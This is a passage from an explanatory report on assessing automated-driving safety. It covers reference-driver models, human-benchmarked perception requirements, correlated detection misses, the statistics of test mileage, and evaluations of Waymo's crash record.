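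The researchers reconstructed the paths of both cars from the video. They removed the volunteer's braking, so that the volunteer's car kept a constant speed, and let each reference driver take over. As a baseline, they also ran the 38 events with no braking, and 24 ended in a crash.

| | Fixed-delay driver | Fuzzy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing against the human (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
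| Later or earlier than the human | later in 27 of 34 | earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay driver crashed in three situations that ordinary people had survived, all involving a car moving sideways unusually fast. At 2 metres per second, a car moves 2.3 metres sideways during the driver's 1.15-second reaction, which is more than the width of most cars. People react sooner when a situation is urgent, but the fixed-delay driver always takes the same time. It also waits longer than people do before it classes the other car as a threat. The volunteers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63 per cent of the events, compared with 35 per cent for the fixed-delay driver.

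The fuzzy driver had the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one of them the other car was still two lanes away. Braking this early distorts the benchmark, even though it seems safe. Suppose a car wobbles slightly in its lane, then swerves across a second or two later. A driver who braked at the wobble would avoid the crash, but a careful person would ignore the wobble and might not avoid it. If they didn't, the benchmark would classify the crash as preventable even though no careful person could have prevented it, and manufacturers would have to build cars that brake at every wobble.

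The sample is small, covers one manoeuvre and comes from American roads. It also includes only near-crashes, so every human driver in it avoided a crash, whereas a reference driver of equal ability might be expected to fail occasionally. This probably matters little, because only three of the 685 cut-ins from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and the researchers suspect that the group drove no better than average. A careful and competent driver should have done better than this group, which suggests that the fixed-delay driver is even worse than it looks.

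In engineering terms, the fixed-delay driver is a specification that fails validation. A manufacturer could verify that its car satisfies the equations and still sell a car that crashes where ordinary motorists don't. Researchers could discover this only because someone had turned the phrase "careful and competent" into equations that could be tested on 38 near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues recommend checking any reference driver against both crashes and near-crashes, and adding some measure of urgency. They also point to a newer model from Waymo, which represents a driver's reaction as growing surprise when another road user does something unexpected.

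A better reference driver would still leave perception out. The equations assume that the driver knows the other car's exact position and speed. An automated car has to get these values from its perception model, which needs its own requirement.

### If a person can see it

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases a checkable requirement on the principle that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either. For example, a light frost on the camera shouldn't stop a network recognising a car that a person would still recognise. The principle covers far more than the barely visible changes that mathematical proofs of robustness usually address.

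To apply the principle, Hu and colleagues first needed a scale for how much an image has changed. Settings such as "add 20 per cent brightness" don't work, because the same setting improves a dark photograph and ruins a bright one. The team used visual information fidelity, an existing formula that estimates how much of the information a person could see in the original remains in the altered version. They subtracted the result from 1, so 0 means no visible information is lost and 1 means all of it is. They then defined two requirements.

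Correctness-preservation concerns right answers. For every type of change there is a threshold, t, up to which people are as accurate as they were on the originals. Within that range the network must be too:

accuracy on images changed by up to t ≥ accuracy on the original images

Prediction-preservation concerns keeping a network's labels the same, even when they are wrong. Its threshold is the most an image can be altered before people stop giving it the same label as the original. Within that range, the network must keep its labels at least as often as it does when images have barely changed. The check doesn't need labelled test images, so it is useful when a developer has plenty of road footage but no one to annotate it.

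The thresholds came from an experiment with about 2,000 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and had to say whether the image contained a car. The experiment tested eight types of change: frost, defocus blur, brightness, contrast, two kinds of colour shift, image compression and random (Gaussian) noise. The researchers made 1,000 altered images for each type and showed each one to five people. They then sorted the results by degree of change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse.

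For frost, the threshold was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for stable answers. The vague standard that a car should see through frost as well as a person does has become a specific requirement that accuracy at recognising cars shall not fall for changes of up to 0.84.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers against these requirements, and none could be shown to comply with 95 per cent confidence. One was ResNet50, a widely used network. On images with Gaussian noise its accuracy was 0.0045 lower than on clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.0061 in that estimate. To pass, the drop plus a margin for uncertainty has to be zero or less:

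0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

The result is above zero, so the test does not show that the network complies, but it does not show that the network fails either. The margin for uncertainty alone is 0.010, so a network would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones before it could pass. ResNet50 classified about 99.53 per cent of the clean images correctly, which left less than half a point of room for improvement, so even a perfect score on the noisy images would not have been enough. None of the 13 networks passed, partly because of the size of the test, and a larger one would be a fairer test.

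### How a poor classifier can pass

Both requirements limit how much a network's performance may deteriorate without requiring it to perform well on the original images. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 correctly labels one of three original photographs and two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy is 33 per cent in both cases, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. A program that answered "car" to every image would satisfy both requirements, since adding frost to the images would not change its answers or its accuracy. An assessor would need to add a minimum accuracy on clean images, and someone would have to choose that minimum.

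The thresholds also hold only for the kind of image that people saw in the experiment. The frost thresholds of 0.84 and 0.91 come from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. In a repeat of the experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution pictures, both thresholds fell to 0.61. A car manufacturer would therefore have to run its own experiment with images from its own cameras on the roads where the car will drive. Viewing 5,000 images for 200 milliseconds each would take 1,000 seconds for each type of change, far less time than people spend labelling a training set.

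The length of the glimpse affects the standard too. Hu and colleagues limited it to a fifth of a second to make the comparison with networks fair, but drivers usually watch a road for longer. If people can tolerate more frost when they have longer to look, the thresholds are too lenient for driving.

A bigger limitation is that the method doesn't check the labels, including the developers' decision about who counts as a pedestrian. No setting on the scale can turn a photograph of somebody walking into a photograph of a wheelchair user. The requirement therefore makes "as well as a human" precise for bad viewing conditions but not for unfamiliar objects.

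In a larger follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), members of the same group, compared 21 networks with answers from 7,718 people on 14 types of image distortion. This time people chose from 16 categories, and the distortion ranged from none to complete destruction of the image. No network matched human accuracy across that range, and the gap was widest for blur. The networks date from early 2024 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

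The best networks beat people in some conditions. On Gaussian noise, three of them were more accurate than people once the change passed 0.85, when people could hardly make anything out. The researchers scored each network from 0 to 1, where 1 meant it was at least as accurate as an average person at every level of distortion. Further training on about 12,000 suitable images raised a standard ResNet50's score from 0.57 to 0.77 on one type of blur. This suggests that developers can bring networks closer to the human standard once they can measure it.

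Shen and colleagues also found that people cope about equally well with several kinds of visual noise, but networks do not. In heavily distorted images, most networks handled evenly distributed noise better than Gaussian noise, though people can hardly tell the two kinds apart. An assessor can therefore measure people on one kind of noise and reuse the result for the others, but has to test the network on each kind separately.

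### From a missed image to a missed car

Requirements like these apply to one image at a time. A car's camera takes many images a second, and missing a pedestrian in one is usually harmless. The danger comes from missing the same pedestrian in several images in a row, and a per-image miss rate does not determine how often that will happen.

Suppose a perception model misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of images, and the car will hit the pedestrian if the model misses five times in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If whatever caused the first miss also causes the next four, the chance is close to 1 per cent. The same miss rate can therefore give collision risks that differ by a factor of a hundred million.

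Real systems fall somewhere in between. If q is the chance that a miss follows a miss, the chance of five in a row is 0.01 × q⁴. Five is also only an example. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system that crashes into a stationary car after fourteen consecutive misses. Its tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one image to the next, drops the car after nine misses, and five more lead to the crash.

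| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Five misses in a row | Fourteen misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 390 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The tracker protects very well against scattered misses but not at all against fully correlated ones. A detector that misses 10 per cent of images at random would therefore be far safer than one that misses 1 per cent in long runs, although its miss rate on an ordinary accuracy test would be ten times higher.

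Long runs of misses are likely because the things that make an object hard to detect, such as its colour, its distance or something standing in front of it, rarely disappear within a fraction of a second. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". In one of their recordings, a laser-based detector lost a distant car for three time steps, probably in part because black surfaces absorb laser pulses. If a tracker had put the chance that the car was there at 99.9 per cent and assumed independent misses at a rate of 5 per cent, its estimate would fall to 11 per cent, because three independent misses are less likely than the car having disappeared. If the tracker allows for misses that persist, its estimate falls only to 87.5 per cent. Assuming independence could therefore cause an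 autonomous car to stop tracking a vehicle that is still in front of it. However, allowing for persistent misses improved the overall tracking scores only slightly.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a similar problem with a real stop sign partly hidden by a person. When the car approached at 25 mph, detection failed systematically and led to an unsafe situation. In some simulated approaches, the predictions began with a "consensus on non-detection", and the sign was recognised only later.

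Anyone who wants to derive a requirement for the perception model from one for the whole vehicle has to deal with this. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that existing safety cases mostly skipped the step. One template had a limit on crashes per million miles at the top and a detector that recognises traffic lights in 87 per cent of images at the bottom, with nothing to connect them. Their own method divides the crashes that a perception model could cause into scenarios, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. For each scenario it multiplies three quantities:

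how often the scenario arises × chance of a dangerous run of misses in it × chance that such a run ends in a crash

The sum over all scenarios, plus an allowance for any that the developers overlooked, must stay below the limit for the vehicle.

Suppose a car turns left across oncoming traffic once every ten miles, and its developers will accept one crash per ten million miles from failing to see an oncoming car. That allows one crash in a million turns. If the car has five images in which to spot the oncoming vehicle, and crashes when it misses all five, the acceptable miss rate per image is about 6 per cent if the errors are independent, but only one in a million if they are fully correlated. The developers therefore need to know how the errors are related before they can set the per-image requirement.

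Salay and colleagues therefore split each scenario again by viewing conditions. Errors caused by rain might be independent between images, but errors caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface will recur in every image, so each condition needs its own formula. They also count only dangerous errors, such as missing a car within 20 metres, whereas standard accuracy scores weight all errors equally. As *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) explains, this is because two scenes can differ in many detections and still lead to the same action, while one missed object can change that action.

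The method works only as well as its list of conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest compiling the list from a published checklist of ways computer vision can go wrong, which Hu and colleagues also used to choose their eight types of change. Salay and colleagues also suggest relying on an American catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which would leave an allowance of 0.6 per cent for overlooked scenarios. They acknowledge that this assumes data about human crashes applies to automated vehicles. Networks often make different mistakes from people, so the true figure could be much larger.

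### Models with no perception output

Testers can check all these perception requirements only if the system produces an output such as a label or a list of nearby objects. Some developers now train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. These end-to-end models may never produce a list of objects, in which case testers can't check whether the car detected a pedestrian.

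There is a respectable argument for building end-to-end driving models. Apperceptive's *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a vision scientist who has worked in the industry, argues that developers have restricted themselves to questions with one right answer because they can score those. But much of what drivers perceive has no single right answer. Two people watching someone at the kerb may disagree about whether that person is about to step out, and both may still drive sensibly. An end-to-end model can learn whatever information is useful for driving, without anyone having to decide whether it is correct. The essay calls the approach promising but expects it to run into trouble, because developers who don't know what information about the world a car needs can hardly be confident that it has enough to drive safely.

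Some of the requirements still apply to an end-to-end car. A tester can compare it with the reference drivers in Regulation No. 157, because that comparison depends only on whether the car crashes. Prediction-preservation could be adapted, since its definition allows any measure of the difference between two outputs. For example, a tester could require that steering and braking stay nearly the same when frost appears on the camera. However, the existing thresholds come from people who pressed a button to say whether they had seen a car, so new ones would have to come from people driving.

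Correctness-preservation is harder to adapt to end-to-end driving models, because it needs a right answer for each image, and there may be several acceptable ways to steer. The calculation of Salay and colleagues can't be applied either, because a network that doesn't list objects gives testers no missed objects to count. Developers can train an end-to-end model to list objects as well as drive, and then write requirements for the list. But a correct list would show only that the network can report objects such as pedestrians, and the part that steers might rely on something else.

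## Working out how much testing would be enough

Testers can count a car's crashes without knowing what its perception model reports, so they can compare the crash rate of any design, including end-to-end models, with that of human drivers. The comparison requires a lot of driving, because people seldom crash and very seldom kill anyone.

### The distance a clean record takes

Suppose a car has a chance r of failing in each mile it drives. Its chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence needs the distance at which such a car would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

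e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

If the car covers that distance without a failure, the assessor can rule out any failure rate above r at 95 per cent confidence. This means that a car with a failure rate of r or higher would fail the test at least 95 times out of 100, not that there is a 95 per cent chance the car is safe enough.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this to the US road death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

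The required test distance depends on the benchmark. By 2024 the American rate was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would shorten the test to 250 million miles. If careful and competent drivers have half the average death rate, testing whether a car matches them would take 550 million miles.

Koopman and Wagner set a far harder target in their 2016 paper. They imagined a million cars that each drive for an hour a day and together have one catastrophic computing failure every 1,000 days. That is one failure per billion hours, so 3/r is three billion hours, which would take the same 100 cars more than 3,400 years. At 25 mph, a billion hours is 25 billion miles, over which about 270 people would die at the American road death rate.

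### After a failure, and for a small improvement

If a death occurs during the test, the test can continue, but the car must now cover the distance over which a car as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5 per cent chance of one death or none. That distance is 4.74/r, and it grows with each further death.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to rule out 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Death rate in the test, per 100 million miles |
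|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 3 | 711 million | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 0.64 |

A fleet with ten deaths must have a death rate about 40 per cent below the human average before an assessor can conclude that it is no worse than average.

It takes much longer to confirm a modest improvement. Suppose a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. But chance makes a count of 43 vary by six or seven either way, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that after 5 billion miles, the fleet would have only a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, and a fleet that was 5 per cent safer would have to drive 215 billion.

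These figures rely on a bell-curve approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, calls inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. The error is small at 11 billion miles, where the fleet would have about 99 deaths, but large for a very safe fleet. If a fleet is 90 per cent safer than human drivers, the approximation gives 70 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles, with one death allowed.

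Testers need fewer miles if they count injuries or crashes instead of deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. According to Kalra and Paddock, testers could show that a fleet was 20 per cent safer than human drivers in 161 million miles by counting injuries, or in 65 million by counting crashes. The assessor then has to assume that a fleet with fewer injuries or crashes also has fewer deaths, which is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow.

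### What an update or a new city does to the count

The formula holds only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later, failures are independent, and the car stays the same. Ordinary commercial decisions undermine all three conditions.

Driving conditions change when a service moves to a new city, and they can change when it expands within the same one. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo, describes an automated service in San Francisco that began in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After its commercial launch, the service moved towards busier streets, and the human crash rate on the roads it used rose to more than 30 per cent above that average. A clean record from the early streets would have been weak evidence about safety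 on the later ones.

This is another case of distribution shift, which more miles of the same kind do not fix. Waymo notes that the cities it serves have no appreciable snowfall. Even with ten times as many miles from those cities, an assessor in Boston would still not know how the cars drive in snow.

Failures stop being independent when every car runs the same software. An update can put the same new fault into the whole fleet at once, and a new city may have a type of junction that every car handles badly. Suppose failures come in bursts of ten. Bursts are then ten times rarer than failures, so the assessor needs 30/r miles without a failure to rule out a failure rate of r. For the American road death rate, that is about 2.75 billion miles. A record of 275 million miles without a failure could mean only that the first burst has not happened yet.

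A software update also changes the system being tested, so on a strict reading the mile count restarts at zero. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 insurance paper, reports 170.7 million driverless miles for Waymo by the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, about 100 million miles in six months, Waymo would have to keep one software version for more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles with it.

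### Starting from prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about the car from before road testing begins. By then, its developers have already run simulations, checked its components and added safety systems. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use this evidence to estimate before the test how likely the car is to be safe, then revise the estimate as the miles accumulate.

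A convenient starting assumption can make the car look safer than the evidence justifies. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini warned in 1993 that testing alone could not establish extremely low failure rates for software. Strigini later helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious way of combining tests with other evidence. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal", and the method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

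Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to American road deaths, with a design goal of a car 100 times safer than the average driver. For a clean record, the least favourable case assigns the 90 per cent to a car that only just meets the goal and the other 10 per cent to one slightly more dangerous than a human driver. This is because a very dangerous car would soon crash, but a slightly too dangerous one is hard to tell from a safe one.

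Each clean mile moves the odds towards the safe car. If p is the human death rate and ε is the goal:

odds after n miles = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

A confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent means 19 to 1. Going from 90 to 95 per cent therefore requires multiplying the odds by 19/9, which takes ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or 69 million miles. Under this formula, the required mileage depends strongly on the starting belief.

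| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as an average driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50 per cent sure needs almost the same distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who starts out 95 per cent sure needs no test. The method reduces the road miles needed by relying on other evidence, so somebody has to show that starting at 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems with similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults, but that history is short for learned driving systems. Zhao and colleagues put more hope in simple safety systems that do not use machine learning, which engineers can check by conventional methods.

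The saving also disappears if someone dies. With one death, the formula raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far more than the 435 million of the classical calculation. The least favourable case is now that the assessor's 90 per cent confidence was in an almost perfect car, because a death would be very unlikely with such a car. The method is harsh here, but it prevents a company from using its original confidence to dismiss the death as bad luck.

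Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more clean miles a car with 69 million would need after getting new software or moving to another city. If the assessor is certain that the new situation is no more dangerous, the old miles count in full. At 99 per cent certainty, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original test. The figure is so high because being fairly sure that the new version is no worse than the old one is a weaker starting point than being 90 per cent sure that it meets the goal.

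A falling rate of human take-overs is not an adequate substitute. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trends to the take-overs in 51 months of Waymo's tests, during which the company kept updating its software. In the 2020 paper, the team recommended forecasts from such trends for planning but argued against basing safety decisions on them. One of the method's developers wrote that "strong claims remain hard to prove" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025.

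### Why equal test scores can hide different behaviour

A high score on held-out test images often doesn't show how a perception model will behave elsewhere, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Training begins with random weights and takes the examples in a random order. Researchers, most of them at Google, trained the same network on the same data many times, changing only these random choices. The models scored almost equally on the usual test images but differed much more on versions with changes such as altered contrast or coarser pixels. Models that detect eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

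The researchers called the problem underspecification. Many different rules fit the training data and pass the test, and chance determines which one a network learns. For example, a network that responds to the painted crossing rather than the pedestrian will pass as long as every pedestrian in the test images is on a crossing.

Later research suggests that a better test score is a reasonable guide when choosing between models, but doesn't guarantee how the chosen one will behave in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher scores on the original kind of data usually did better on changed data too, with some exceptions. Damien Teney and colleagues (2022) then found real datasets on which the higher-scoring models sometimes did worse on changed data.

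A developer can retrain a network without altering its design or its data, get the same test score, and still have a model that makes different mistakes in fog than the previous version did. The assessor therefore needs to test the version that will go into the cars, under changed conditions as well as the usual ones.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now driven more than 200 times as far without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to measure some differences between its cars and human drivers precisely.

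Waymo publishes the percentage reduction for each type of crash and the number of crashes avoided. The counts and intervals below follow from those figures, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
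| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 per cent, cyclists by 86 per cent and motorcyclists by 82 per cent. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes is not very surprising, because a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

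The human benchmark is the average driver in the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This largely avoids the road-mix error that can make a worse system look better. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for airbags and serious injuries this way, so the overall result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

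Insurance claims provide a separate check. In a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Newer cars have better safety equipment, so the researchers also compared Waymo with people driving recent models and still found reductions of 86 and 90 per cent. Unlike crash counts, these claims depend on who is liable.

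The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately. By the 3/r rule, even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show a death rate no higher than the 2013 national average. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds for deaths, but for injuries, a large fleet with a large safety advantage has driven enough miles to show a difference.

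### Checks and criticism from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared autonomous vehicles with human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, but human drivers often don't report it. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

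Teoh and colleagues counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. For crashes known to have caused injury, it was 81 per cent lower. They did not correct for crashes that people fail to report, yet their results agree with Waymo's, which is strong evidence that Waymo's choice of method did not create the advantage.

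The averages combine cities with different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco and 3 per cent above in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it shows almost nothing either way. The figure for cyclists, based on three crashes, is also inconclusive. It was 19 per cent above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62 per cent below that rate to more than three times as high.

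A weakness of the study is that the companies wrote the crash accounts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the reports of every American operator and compared its answers with separate data fields. In 26 crashes, the contact points on the vehicles showed that the automated car had hit the other one, but the model identified this from the text in only seven. The accounts also often omitted police involvement. IIHS's human researchers may have read more carefully than the model, but they could not recover facts that a company had left out. Even so, they would have had to miss about two-thirds of the relevant crashes for Waymo's true rate to equal the human rate.

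Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimated that, across all operators, this explains about 42 per cent of the difference in how often crashes cause injury. It does not explain why crashes are rarer. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

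The choice of outcomes also matters. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) refocused its public website on the most severe crashes. The emphasis is defensible, and the company still lets people download data on minor collisions, but it means Waymo decides which results most people see. Scanlon and colleagues recommend that companies publish their benchmarks in advance and justify the periods they report, which would make selective reporting harder.

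Quartz (2026) reports another reservation, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. IIHS's president accepted that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he said that federal data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate from the 41 driverless crashes of the same kind that it counted for Waymo's former rival Cruise.

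### What a certifier still needs before deployment

These results show that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers in a few American cities. A certifier has to decide whether to approve a new car, or Waymo's next version in a snowy city, before any such record exists. Waymo itself uses a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, then uses crash data to check that judgement.

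Waymo's data also combines many versions of its software. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. Most of the miles are recent, so the average is not badly out of date, but a dangerous new version could drive for some time before it changed a result based on 271 million miles. At the average human rate, the fleet would have a serious crash about every five million miles. Waymo now drives that far in under two weeks, so a version as bad as an average driver would show up within a few months. A version twice as dangerous as the current one would be much harder to detect, because the current one has had only three serious crashes.

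The comparison also does not directly address the careful-and-competent standard. Teoh and colleagues caution that a car with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily "safe", because the human rate includes impaired and aggressive drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

A rough calculation suggests that Waymo would do well in such a comparison. A human driver would have to be more than five times safer than average to match its injury record. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. Even if no crash involved more than one of these factors, a driver who avoided all such crashes would be only slightly more than twice as safe as average. But those figures are old and cover deaths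 rather than injuries, and careful drivers differ from average ones in other ways too.

Proving safety on public roads also exposes the public to risk during the test. If a new car were exactly as dangerous as the average American driver, three people would be expected to die during the 275 million miles needed to rule that out. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and rules that change as evidence arrives. A certifier could approve a small fleet, compare its minor crashes with those of human drivers after a few million miles, and allow more cars only if the results are good. This would limit the harm, but the certifier would still have to make a judgement before the first car was released. Britain's government took a similar position when it declined to set a numerical target for allowing cars onto the road.

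### Simulated miles

Simulation seems to offer a solution, because it can supply any number of miles without endangering anyone. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on the road. If simulated miles were as good as real ones, Waymo would have covered the 275 million miles more than 36 times.

The value of simulated miles depends on what the simulator contains. A car's real crash rate includes crashes in situations that the simulator reproduces properly and crashes in situations that it omits or gets wrong. Extra simulated miles make the estimate of the first part more precise but don't improve the estimate of the second. Suppose a simulator has no wet roads that reflect headlights, and a perception model mistakes those reflections for lane markings. The car could drive 10 billion simulated miles without that fault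 causing a crash.

*TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator with realistic traffic and uses it to test the part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, that decides where the car goes. In about 6,000 runs, the software crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the paper's figure for an average human driver. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every other vehicle and the colour of the traffic lights, so the result doesn't account for the perception errors a real car would also make.

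A bad result like this is much easier to check than a good one. If the simulator is right, a real car with the same software and near-perfect perception should crash about once every 240 miles, so a few thousand miles on a closed track would show whether the estimate is roughly correct. If a simulator predicts one death per billion miles, nobody can confirm that without driving billions of real miles. Developers can therefore rely on simulation to find faults and reject systems with many of them well before they can rely on it to show that a system is extremely safe.

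Starting from real crashes is one way to make simulation more credible. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes cover only situations in which human drivers failed, and a network that makes different mistakes may cause crashes that no human driver would have had.

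Simulation can still reduce the amount of road testing by supporting the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires. An assessor who accepts the simulations might start with 90 per cent confidence and ask for 69 million clean miles, while one who doubts them might start with 50 per cent and ask for 273 million. The difference of about 200 million miles comes from their disagreement about the simulator, which they can settle only by comparing it with real driving.

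## Inspecting a learned classifier when everything about it is disclosed

Road tests and simulations show how a car behaves in the situations they cover. To judge how it will behave in others, an assessor might want to inspect the perception model to find out what it responds to. Under Britain's draft principles, manufacturers aren't asked to explain their vehicles' decisions, but one could cooperate fully and hand over the code, the weights, the training data and the logs of every drive.

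### What each disclosure establishes

The code shows how developers built and trained the network, including its layout, its loss function and how images are processed before the first layer. Sometimes this answers a question for every possible input. If the code shrinks a 60-degree camera view to 224 by 224 pixels, a person 80 metres ahead will be about one pixel wide and less than five tall, and training cannot make the network reliable at that distance.

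In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article on computerised decisions, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out that a machine learning system's source code reveals only the learning method, not the decision rule, which comes from the data. They add that even experts who read the code of ordinary software often struggle to predict what it will do.

The weights contain the rule because, together with the code, they determine the network's output for every image. The assessor can run any image through the network and see the result. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with the usual 256 brightness levels per colour channel, can take 256^150,528 forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits. The assessor can't try them all, so predicting the outputs for untried images requires a shorter description of the rule.

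An inspector can see gaps in the training data, such as the absence of wheelchair users from SMIRK's catalogue. If 95 per cent of the pedestrians in the images are on painted crossings, the inspector may also suspect that the network has learned to respond to the paint. The data can't confirm this because networks trained on the same examples can learn different rules, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

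Logs record what the car did. If they include the raw camera images, the assessor can replay an incident, change one detail and see whether the classifier's output changes. Logs can also help prove which rule was in force. Kroll and colleagues want computer systems to demonstrate "procedural regularity", meaning that they made every decision under rules announced in advance and applied consistently. One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment. Like a sealed envelope, it lets a company fix its rule beforehand and later prove that it has not swapped that rule for another. A car manufacturer could use this to show that the weights in its cars on the road are the ones the assessor tested. Kroll and colleagues are clear that this would not make the rule a good one.

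### Four kinds of opacity

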